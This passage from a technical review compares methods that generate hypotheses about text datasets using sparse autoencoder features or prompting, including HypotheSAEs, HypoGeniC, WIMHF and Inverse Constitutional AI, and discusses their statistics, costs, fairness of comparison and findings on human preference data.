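where N is the number of texts and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program searches for a λ that leaves exactly H nonzero coefficients, where H is the number of hypotheses the analyst wants. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic loss takes the place of the squared error. For pairs of headlines, Movva and colleagues subtracted one headline's features from the other's and ran the regression on the differences.

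GPT-4o then writes a label for each selected feature. Its prompt contains ten texts on which the feature is strongly active, usually from the top tenth of its positive activations, and ten on which it is weakly active, from the bottom tenth. Using weakly active texts instead of inactive ones makes the task harder, which leads to more precise labels. Suppose a feature is active on restaurant reviews that mention rude staff. Most inactive reviews will be about something else, so "complains about the service" would separate the two groups well. The weakly active reviews probably include other complaints about service, which rule out that label.

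HypotheSAEs chooses among the three candidate labels for each feature by having the cheaper GPT-4o-mini mark which of 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts have the property each label describes. Each label's score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked texts that are strongly active) and recall (the share of strongly active texts that are marked).

Movva and colleagues tested whether this last step helps. They generated ten labels for each of 20 features of Yelp restaurant reviews and compared the best label for each feature with the worst. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. On new reviews, the best labels together explained 76% of the variance in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best label, about disputes over billing or refunds, predicted ratings, but the worst, about the restaurant trying to address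 a complaint, did not. An analyst with only the worst label would have concluded that the feature was unrelated to ratings.

### What a good label guarantees

The regression selects features, but the analyst ends up with labels. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the translation can lose. Let S(feature) be the separation score of the feature, computed from the average outcomes of active and inactive texts, and let S(label) be the score of the property that the label describes. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

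S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{share of texts without the property, share of texts on which the feature is inactive}

Precision here is the share of texts with the property that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that have the property. A perfect label has a δ of zero.

The proof first compares the texts that have the property with the texts on which the feature is active. Most of these texts belong to both groups, and only the mismatched texts, which belong to just one, can make the groups' average outcomes differ. Mismatched texts make up a share 1 − precision of the texts with the property and a share 1 − recall of the active texts. Since every outcome is between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most m, the larger of these shares.

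The same mismatched texts also make the texts without the property differ from the inactive texts. These two groups are usually much larger, so the mismatch changes their averages less. If q is the smaller group's share of the corpus, their averages differ by at most m(1 − q)/q. Adding the two limits gives m/q, which is δ.

For example, suppose a feature has a separation of 0.25, its label has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90, and q is 0.90. Then m is 0.15, and δ is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17. The hypothesis therefore has a separation of at least 0.08. This bound assumes the worst case, in which every mismatched text has the outcome that reduces separation most. Most labels will lose much less.

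The bound gives a reason to look for predictive features and accurate labels, but it is too loose to certify most hypotheses. Only one of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines had a separation above 0.17. For a feature with a separation of 0.17 or less, the bound guarantees nothing when the label has the precision and recall in the example.

The F1 score from the labelling step can't be used directly in the formula either, because it comes from a sample with no texts where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of the corpus, and its label fits all of those texts but also 2% of the rest. Then the feature is inactive on about half the texts that fit the label, so the precision is about 0.5, however high the F1 was. Evidence for a hypothesis has to come from annotating held-out texts, which Movva and colleagues also did.

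### How HypoGeniC searches

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, introduced HypoGeniC, which repeats the proposing and checking many times. A language model first reads a few labelled examples and proposes hypotheses, which form a bank. The method then goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, it takes the k hypotheses with the highest rewards and has the model predict the label using each of them in turn. The reward of hypothesis i is

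rᵢ = (share of its predictions that were correct) + α √(log t / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of examples on which the method has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of examples processed so far, and α is a setting. This rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials. With α at 0.5 and t at 100, a hypothesis that was right 60 times out of 100 has a reward of 0.71. One that was right 6 times out of 10 has a reward of 0.94, so it gets tried again sooner.

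When enough hypotheses get an example wrong, the example goes into a separate pool. Once the pool is full, the model uses it to propose new hypotheses to explain the failures. The old and new hypotheses with the highest rewards then stay in the bank. This partly solves a problem with random samples, since the model's input now includes cases that its earlier hypotheses did not cover.

HypoGeniC works with little data. Zhou and colleagues used 200 training examples per task and banks of 3 or 20 hypotheses. With that many examples, its hypotheses were about 12 percentage points more accurate than fine-tuned models at predicting which of two headlines got more clicks. For hotel reviews, it suggested that reviews mentioning a birthday, anniversary or other personal experience are more likely to be genuine, an idea Zhou and colleagues considered new.

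The reward has a drawback for an analyst who wants a long list of differences. It measures a hypothesis's accuracy over all the examples on which the method tries it, including those to which it doesn't apply. For example, the hypothesis that headlines mentioning photographs get more clicks doesn't help with most pairs, because neither headline mentions photographs. Its accuracy will be close to 50% even if it is reliable where it applies. Broad hypotheses, such as "uses strong emotional language", apply more often, so they tend to push narrow ones out of the bank.

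### Recovering known topics

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with HypoGeniC, BERTopic and NLParam. Of these three, only HypoGeniC relies on prompting throughout. BERTopic clusters text embeddings into topics, and a language model then names the topics that predict the label. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the label and uses a language model to describe the network's units.

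Two of the datasets had known answers. Wiki contains 11,979 Wikipedia articles, and Bills contains about 21,000 bills from the US Congress. People had sorted all of these texts into detailed topics. The researchers marked a text as positive if it belonged to one of the five most common topics, such as Atlantic tropical cyclones or episodes of *The Simpsons*. Each method had to work out what the positive texts were about. A harder version of Wiki used 15 topics.

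Each hypothesis was paired with a topic, and its F1 score measures how well the texts with the property match the texts in the topic. HypotheSAEs had an average F1 of 0.58 on Wiki with five topics, 0.47 on Wiki with 15 topics and 0.67 on Bills. BERTopic was fairly close, at 0.48, 0.40 and 0.65. NLParam never exceeded 0.32, and HypoGeniC never exceeded 0.25. On the five-topic version of Wiki, HypotheSAEs found two of the topics exactly. Its other three hypotheses were related to the topics but too broad or too narrow, such as New York State routes instead of roads in the whole Northeast. Two of HypoGeniC's five hypotheses were unrelated to any of the topics.

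This is good evidence that learned features can recover topics, but topics are what embeddings represent best. BERTopic's scores suggest that much of the advantage comes simply from using embeddings. The test is also poorly suited to HypoGeniC's reward. Only 15% of the articles are positive, so always predicting "negative" is 85% accurate. A correct hypothesis about one of the five topics raises accuracy to only about 88%, so its reward is barely higher than that of a useless hypothesis.

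### Headlines, reviews and speeches

The other three datasets are closer to the data an analyst would have. Headlines contains pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy tested for the same article, labelled by which one got more clicks. Yelp contains 200,000 training reviews with star ratings. Congress contains 114,000 excerpts from speeches given in 2005–2007, labelled by the speaker's party.

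Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini annotated held-out texts for every hypothesis, and a regression predicted the label from all 20. A hypothesis counted as significant if its coefficient passed a Bonferroni-corrected threshold. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses, with the predictive power of all 20 in brackets. Predictive power is measured by AUC for Headlines and Congress, and by R², the share of variance explained, for Yelp.

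| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Significant, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

HypotheSAEs leads by a wide margin in the number of significant hypotheses but only slightly in predictive power. On Congress speeches, HypoGeniC's list predicts a speaker's party almost as well with five significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs' list does with 15, which fits how HypoGeniC's reward works. On headlines, HypoGeniC's three significant hypotheses had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.58, whereas 11 of the 15 from HypotheSAEs had an AUC of 0.53 or less. Because HypotheSAEs found many narrow differences rather than a few broad ones, an analyst who wants to know everything that sets two text sets apart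 would prefer its longer list.

The number of significant hypotheses is an imperfect measure of how many differences a method found. The joint regression reduces the credit for repetition, because each hypothesis has to add something to the others. But with 10,000 held-out reviews, hypotheses that differ only slightly in wording can each be significant. Six of HypotheSAEs' 15 significant hypotheses about Yelp are complaints about service or staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff". On Congress, the hypothesis that a speech discusses economic growth was significant even though its separation was only 0.01. It barely distinguishes the parties on its own, and became significant only when the regression held the other hypotheses fixed.

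HypoGeniC did better on Yelp, where its hypotheses explained 78% of the variance in ratings, compared with 76% for HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues reply that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses just restate the rating. One of them, that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explained 67% of the variance by itself. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning, dishonest business practices or rude staff, which are problems a restaurant owner could act on.

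This reply is convincing. Zhou and colleagues would probably accept it, since they had excluded sentiment analysis from their own tests on the grounds that language models would already know the answers. But if predictive power is a poor guide to the value of hypotheses on Yelp, then HypotheSAEs' small leads in AUC on the other two datasets are also weak evidence that its hypotheses are better.

Human ratings are a better guide to usefulness. Three computational social science researchers who had not worked on the method rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches, without seeing them grouped by method. By majority vote, 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses were helpful, 29 were clear enough to apply to new texts, and 23 were both. BERTopic came second, with seven that were both. The gap is smaller as a share of each method's significant hypotheses, at 77% for HypotheSAEs and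 64% for BERTopic.

HypotheSAEs also added to what earlier research had found in the same data. Economists had listed 300 phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speeches, and counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61. When Movva and colleagues asked HypotheSAEs for 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant, and adding these to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

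#### A significant hypothesis that was misleading

The strongest sign of a Republican speech in HypotheSAEs' list was the procedural request "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation of 0.30. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) showed that the phrase marks the majority party, whichever party that is. About 95% of the speeches in that paper's version of the data came from sessions with a Republican majority. The phrase no longer predicted party once the paper controlled for the session, and the relationship reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

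Held-out testing could not have revealed the confounder, because the held-out speeches came from the same period. Methods that don't use SAEs can have the same problem. BERTopic's list also included requests for unanimous consent, and a prompted model could easily have proposed the phrase. Sengupta and colleagues found the confounder with a language model agent that could choose control variables and run new regressions, which neither HypotheSAEs nor HypoGeniC does.

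### What the SAE contributes

HypotheSAEs differs from the other methods in several ways at once, so its lead might have little to do with the SAE. To check this, Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE and kept the rest of the method the same. In one version, the lasso selected 20 of the 1,536 raw embedding dimensions. Another version first compressed the embeddings to 256 dimensions with principal component analysis, and a third trained a network with 20 hidden units to predict the label.

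| Source of the features | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Average fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.84 |
| Raw embedding dimensions | 30 | 0.55 |
| Network trained on the label | 27 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.55 |

This is the cleanest evidence for using an SAE. GPT-4o described SAE features much more accurately than it described the alternatives, and the resulting hypotheses overlapped less. But even raw embedding dimensions, which are hard to interpret, led to 30 significant hypotheses, more than HypoGeniC's 20 or NLParam's 24. So part of HypotheSAEs' lead over those methods comes from the rest of the procedure, presumably from selecting features using all the texts and labelling them carefully.

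The researchers also measured how much predictive power each stage loses, which varied by dataset. On Headlines, the largest loss came from converting embeddings into SAE features, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. A larger SAE did not help, perhaps because the dataset was too small to train it. On Yelp, most of the loss came from turning features into labels and annotations. On Congress, labelling lost nothing, and the only drop came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 features, which suggests that the speeches contain more than 20 differences worth reporting.

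An analyst can measure these losses before relying on the results. In *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for the method's code, Movva recommends first fitting a simple regression from the embeddings to the label. If the embeddings don't predict the label on held-out texts, the method is unlikely to find anything.

### What each method cost

Movva and colleagues recorded the time and cost of generating 20 hypotheses on Congress, at OpenAI's prices in January 2025.

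| Method | Training excerpts used | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 9.6 hours | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 20,000 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |

HypoGeniC and NLParam cost more because they use a language model to score hypotheses on the training examples. HypotheSAEs uses a regression instead, and most of its cost comes from choosing between candidate labels. When the researchers generated only one label per feature and did not check it, the cost fell to $0.15. This version found 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15, with the same AUC.

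The table leaves out the cost of testing the hypotheses. Checking 20 hypotheses on all 12,000 held-out excerpts takes 240,000 annotations, 20 times as many as HypotheSAEs needed to choose its labels. At the same rate, this would add about $23 to the cost of any of the methods, bringing the totals to roughly $24 for HypotheSAEs and $34 for HypoGeniC, a much less impressive difference. Testing on fewer texts could save most of the $23, but it would make weak differences harder to confirm.

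The method now uses newer models. According to Movva, generating hypotheses from 20,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini takes about two minutes and costs around $0.40, and testing 20 hypotheses on 2,000 held-out reviews costs $3.50. Here too, testing accounts for most of the cost, and a prompting method would also need it.

### Was the comparison fair?

Movva and colleagues limited HypoGeniC and NLParam to 20,000 training examples because running either on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have cost over $500 and taken 78 hours. The limit probably made little difference, because HypotheSAEs' lead was largest on Headlines, which has only 8,800 training pairs and so was not affected, and because 20,000 examples is far more than the 200 that Zhou and colleagues had used.

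The choice of proposer is a more serious problem. GPT-4o wrote the hypotheses for HypotheSAEs, NLParam and BERTopic. HypoGeniC uses a single model for proposing and scoring, and the researchers left it at its default, the weaker GPT-4o-mini. This gave the weakest proposer to the only method that relied on prompting throughout, which had the most to gain from a good one. Sengupta and colleagues' experiments with their own prompting method, ExperiGen, suggest that the proposer can matter a great deal. When they changed only the proposer, accuracy at detecting fake reviews ranged from 61% with a small Qwen model to 73% with OpenAI's o3.

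The settings also favoured HypotheSAEs. The researchers tuned its dictionary size for each dataset and also tuned BERTopic's cluster size, but ran HypoGeniC with its default settings. On Wiki, they also adjusted which texts GPT-4o saw when labelling, so that the labels would be about as specific as the reference topics. They describe this as a judgement call. An analyst might reasonably make the same adjustment, but wouldn't normally know how specific the right answers are.

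Using GPT-4o-mini both to generate and to evaluate hypotheses is a limited concern. A method could learn to produce hypotheses that suit this model's mistakes, but HypoGeniC and NLParam had the same opportunity because they also used it to score hypotheses during their search. The version of HypotheSAEs that skipped the label check did almost as well, although it never used GPT-4o-mini until the final test. Xu and colleagues also found that a Qwen model agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 95.3% of 600 judgements about whether a bill summary had a given property.

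Two models can still make the same mistakes, so comparisons with people are more informative. Sengupta and colleagues had three experts annotate 1,000 tweets and Reddit comments for properties such as metaphor and politically charged language. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.79 against the experts' majority vote. That is good enough to rank hypotheses, but GPT-4o could still make the kind of errors that led Zhong and colleagues' validator to overestimate differences.

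All these results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are far weaker than current models. Better models should improve both the labels in HypotheSAEs and the proposals in HypoGeniC, but these experiments can't show which method would gain more. Prompting probably has more room to improve, because it relies on the language model to propose hypotheses rather than to label learned features. Movva and colleagues also didn't test the simpler approach of having a strong model read many samples and validating everything it proposes.

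### A later comparison with equal proposers

Sengupta and colleagues removed one of these problems by giving HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC the same proposer, Qwen3-32B. They measured how accurately GPT-4o predicted the labels of new texts from each method's hypotheses. HypoGeniC did better on seven of the eight text tasks. The gap was large for fake reviews (76% against 63%) and small for news headlines (63% against 62%). HypotheSAEs was ahead only on congressional speeches, by 73.9% to 72.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

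Most of these tasks had fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very few for training an SAE. Congress was the largest, with 40,000 training examples, so the results fit the idea that HypotheSAEs needs a large corpus. But HypoGeniC also won on two tasks with 4,000 to 5,000 examples.

Accuracy is also a questionable measure here, for the same reason as on Yelp. GPT-4o reached 73.7% on the speeches without any hypotheses, by reasoning about each speech, so the hypotheses from either method added almost nothing. Accuracy also favours a few broad hypotheses over many narrow ones. The two comparisons are therefore compatible, with HypoGeniC's hypotheses often better for predicting the label, especially with little data, and HypotheSAEs finding more separate differences in a large corpus.

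### Discovering unknown concepts

HypotheSAEs appeared when many researchers were losing confidence in SAEs. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the same team, summarises the evidence that led to this. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's original activations, even when training data was scarce or the labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods, including just asking a language model, were better than SAEs at detecting them. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Another study had disappointing results when using SAEs to remove biosecurity knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind's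 interpretability team responded to findings like these by giving SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they all concern known concepts. In each task, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect it, add it or remove it. SAEs predictably do badly at this, because their reconstructions lose some of the information available to a classifier trained directly on the original activations. Finding out which concepts predict clicks is a different problem, because the analyst doesn't start with a concept. The analyst needs a list of candidates to search through, and an SAE provides one. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the analyst doesn't know that it is relevant. For example, a researcher who is familiar with surprise may not know in advance that it makes people click on headlines.

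They add that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. A feature for surprise that misses half the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but once it has suggested the hypothesis, a language model can annotate the headlines for surprise without the feature.

The distinction is a good reason not to dismiss HypotheSAEs because of the negative results, but the point about unreliable features is only partly right. Annotation catches false hypotheses that bad features suggest, but it can't recover true ones that the method never proposed. A feature that misses half the relevant texts, or is active on many irrelevant ones, will predict the label less well, so the lasso may not select it and the method may miss a true hypothesis.

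Peng and colleagues' argument also doesn't show that SAEs are better than prompting at discovery. They write that the simple methods that beat SAEs on known concepts are less suited to listing unknown ones. This is true of a classifier, which can only detect concepts chosen in advance, but a language model can also list candidate concepts, as GPT-3 did for Zhong and colleagues in 2022. Choosing between SAEs and prompting therefore requires direct comparisons, and the main one Peng and colleagues cite is the HypotheSAEs experiment, which gave HypoGeniC a weaker proposer.

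## Explaining human preference labels with WIMHF and with Inverse Constitutional AI

A second direct comparison between SAE features and prompting uses preference data. Movva and colleagues adapted HypotheSAEs to preference pairs in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF) and compared this method with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a prompting method for the same kind of data. Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted which answer people preferred, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. Counting significant results favours WIMHF in several ways, so its real advantage is probably smaller. But ICAI also missed some of the largest effects in the data, including a preference for unsafe answers.

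### Learning how two answers differ

WIMHF subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's, e_A − e_B, and trains the SAE on the difference. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, subtraction removes much of what they share, such as the topic, so the SAE learns how answers tend to differ. The SAE has only 32 features, and the average pair activates four of them. Wedgwood and colleagues used the same design to study LLM judges.

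The features are signed. A positive value means that answer A has more of a property, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that the feature detects no difference. The ReLU step in HypotheSAEs would set every negative value to zero, so "B has more" would look the same as "no difference". Movva and colleagues removed the ReLU because they found that SAEs with it learned many concepts twice, once for each answer. They also trained the SAE to rebuild each difference both from its first eight features alone and from all 32, which encourages the first eight to capture broad differences and the rest to capture finer ones.

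None of this uses the labels, so WIMHF can describe a set of answers before anyone has rated them. This is useful because raters can't express a preference about something that never varies. For example, raters for both PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the topic. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

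To label a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs on which the feature's value is very high and describes how answer A differs from answer B. It does this five times with different samples, producing five candidate labels. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs on which the feature is active and marks, for each label, which answer fits it better or that neither does. A label's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the label with the highest fidelity and drops the feature if that correlation is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

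This filter is lenient because, with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, which suggests that many labels describe their features only loosely, although comparing a continuous value with a three-way mark also lowers the correlation. As with HypotheSAEs, the SAE made the features much easier to describe. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed with the SAE, compared with 12.7 when Movva and colleagues replaced it with the embedding dimensions that varied most, and 4.9 when they used principal components.

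Finally, WIMHF fits a logistic regression for each remaining feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Without the control for length, features that mostly track length appear among the preferences. For readability, Movva and colleagues report the effects as changes in win rate. A change of +20 points means that an answer with more of the property wins about 60% of the time, and an answer with less of it wins about 40%.

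### What the raters turned out to prefer

On Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect on Arena. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one chatbot typically refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied.

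Movva and colleagues tested whether the feature had identified the right pairs. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest, then used the altered data to train a reward model, which predicts which answer raters will prefer. The model's accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its accuracy on other skills did not change significantly. This is better evidence than a significant coefficient because it shows that someone can act on the finding.

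Other preferences varied between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances of being preferred on Reddit and Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who mixes these datasets would train a model on conflicting preferences.

A label can describe a feature correctly and still mislead readers about why raters preferred one answer. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Raters probably disliked mentions of sustainability that were irrelevant to the request. For example, when one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer opened by saying that sustainability should come first. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise sustainability wherever it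 comes up.

Community Alignment also includes some raters' own explanations of their choices, and WIMHF did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations mentioned something covered by at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore reflect some of what raters say they care about, but the test is easy to pass, since even random inactive features often match an explanation.

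### How Inverse Constitutional AI finds principles

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the judgements and looks for a list of at most n principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The best list has the highest agreement, which is the share of pairs on which the model's choice matches the original label.

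In ICAI, a language model reads one pair at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and suggests short principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". ICAI clusters the principles by their embeddings and keeps one at random from each cluster. For each pair, a model then uses each remaining principle to vote for one of the answers, or marks the principle as not relevant. ICAI discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs and ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones.

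ICAI uses two prompts to generate principles, and one of them tells the model that the annotator was trying to pick bad answers. Without that prompt, the model would tend to explain choices by the answers' good qualities and miss a preference for, say, needlessly long answers. Findeis and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the "preferred" answers were false, useless or rude. The resulting constitutions reproduced 84% of the labels with both prompts, compared with 63% with a single neutral prompt that asked for only one principle.

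Testing the proposed principles mattered even more, and checking proposals also provided much of the value in Zhong and colleagues' system. On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences, the researchers reversed all the labels so that the model could not rely on its own preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. When the researchers skipped the testing step and picked principles at random, agreement was only 41%.

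Agreement with the labels reveals less about a constitution's accuracy when the labels reflect ordinary preferences. On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o agreed with 73% without a constitution and 68% with one. Its choices already mostly matched the raters', so even a constitution whose principles were all correct could hardly raise agreement.

Very different constitutions can also fit the same labels equally well, and a principle that fits may not be one that any rater followed. For example, some AlpacaEval constitutions favoured redundant information, which raters probably did not want. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, suggests collecting preferences from raters who state their principles in advance, so that researchers can compare ICAI's lists with the raters' own.

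### The comparison

Movva and colleagues ran ICAI with its published code and settings on five datasets and took its ten highest-ranked principles for each. From WIMHF they took the ten features with the largest coefficients. They then fitted regressions on each method's ten predictors separately and a joint regression on all 20, controlling for length throughout. The joint regression tested whether each predictor added information beyond the other 19.

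| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF had more significant predictors on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, PKU-SafeRLHF, the methods tied in the separate regressions and ICAI led by 8 to 4 in the joint one. This dataset is about safety, and WIMHF's features for it overlap. Two have nearly the same label, that the answer fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing, and a third is about advice on committing or concealing wrongdoing. A few clear principles about harm could make several such features redundant. ICAI came fairly close on HH-RLHF, which also contains many harmful requests, so ICAI may do best where a few broad principles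 determine most choices.

ICAI's principles were generally broader than WIMHF's features. For example, one of its ten principles for Arena was that the answer "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". Two readers could easily disagree about whether an answer does this, though the principle may well predict votes. None of the ten captured the preference for unsafe answers or for Markdown. On Community Alignment, ICAI tended to miss specific dislikes, such as a dislike of sustainability and luxury recommendations.

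### Why ICAI prefers broad principles

ICAI's ranking explains much of this. If a principle is relevant to a share r of N pairs and picks the preferred answer in a share a of those, its score is

correct − incorrect = N · r · (2a − 1)

A principle with low accuracy can therefore still score well if it applies to almost every pair. On PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found that choosing the answer with a numbered list was relevant to only 18% of pairs and right for 72% of those, a net score of about 8 votes per 100 pairs. Choosing the "overly lengthy" answer was right only 58% of the time but was relevant to 97% of pairs, so its net score was about 15. ICAI would rank the length principle higher, although the preference for numbered lists is much stronger where it applies. HypoGeniC's reward favours broad hypotheses even more strongly.

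The 10% cut-off may have removed the refusal principle. In a separate check, Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for explicit refusals on Arena and found them in 8.8% of pairs. If ICAI's model judged relevance similarly, ICAI would have discarded any principle about refusals, however accurate. An analyst who cares about rare but serious preferences should lower the cut-off.

The cut-off can't explain the missing Markdown preference, because formatting differs in nearly half of Arena's pairs. Findeis and colleagues had found a similar preference with ICAI. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 Arena and PRISM pairs, picked out possible biases by hand and tested them on more data. On Arena, the numbered-list principle was relevant to 46% of pairs and matched the human label in 62% of those. So ICAI can find a formatting preference when it tests many candidates and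 a person reads beyond the top ten. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a bias missing from a constitution may still be present in the data.

### Is counting significant features a fair score?

As in the HypothesAEs experiments, the separate regressions give less credit for repetition. But the test is more similar to WIMHF's selection method than to ICAI's. WIMHF chooses features that predict preference after controlling for length, and the regressions also control for length. ICAI's ranking does not, so a principle such as "provides more detail" could rank high because raters like long answers, then turn out not to be significant in the test.

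The two methods also seem to have supplied different kinds of data. For ICAI, a language model annotated which answer fitted each principle better. For WIMHF, the regressions apparently used the SAE's own activations, which would test the features rather than the labels an analyst reads. The labels had an average fidelity of 0.33, so testing them could give quite different results. The HypotheSAEs experiments were stricter because they tested the labels.

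Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance when a dataset is large. On Community Alignment, 29 of WIMHF's 31 labelled features significantly predicted preference when tested one at a time. Six of the 31 changed the win rate by three points or less, so at least four of these small effects were significant. A method can get as much credit for finding one of these small effects as for finding that voters tend to reject refusals.

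The proposer may also have mattered. GPT-5 wrote WIMHF's labels, but Movva and colleagues don't name the model that ran ICAI. Findeis and colleagues had mostly run it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If the comparison used those models, it had the same problem as the HypoGeniC experiment, where the prompting method had the weaker model.

Three machine learning researchers rated 47 of WIMHF's features. By majority, they found 41 helpful and all 47 clear. They did not rate ICAI's principles, so the ratings show that WIMHF's output is good but not whether it is better than ICAI's. In their October 2025 preprint, Movva and colleagues presented the count of significant features without qualification. In the conference version, they add that such methods can be evaluated in other ways, since the aim is to find things that people can act on.

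By that standard, ICAI's specific omissions are stronger evidence for WIMHF than the overall count of 43 to 28. A developer who read ICAI's ten principles before training on Arena data would not have learned from them that voters reward unsafe answers.

### What the joint regression implies about using both

In the joint regression, 34 of WIMHF's 43 significant predictors remained significant, as did 21 of ICAI's 28. If the two methods had found the same differences, most of one list would have become redundant. The combined total of 55 is 12 more than WIMHF had alone, which is a reason to consider pooling the lists.

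The benefit varied by dataset. On Community Alignment, the joint regression had eight significant predictors and WIMHF alone had nine, so adding ICAI's principles did not increase the count. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the joint totals were 13 and 12, while neither method had more than nine alone. These totals are only a rough guide to the number of distinct differences, because overlapping predictors can both be significant, as with the Yelp complaints about staff. For example, an answer that "directly answers the user's question with specifics" will often also give practical suggestions.

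### How much the features leave out

Movva and colleagues also measured how well WIMHF's features predict preferences compared with less interpretable methods. They trained a reward model on each dataset to estimate the best achievable AUC, and fitted a regression on the full embedding differences, which the SAE reduces to 32 features.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
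| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

On Arena, the features capture nearly everything the reward model can predict. On HH-RLHF, they capture only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and most of the loss occurs before the SAE is applied. The AUC falls by 0.142 from the reward model to the embeddings and by another 0.060 from the embeddings to the features, and even a perfect dictionary could recover only the 0.060.

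Part of the problem may be that WIMHF embeds the answers without the prompt. A refusal is good only if the request was harmful, and a clarifying question helps only if something is unclear. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combined the prompt's embedding with the answers' embeddings raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789. Averaged over the datasets, the added terms changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

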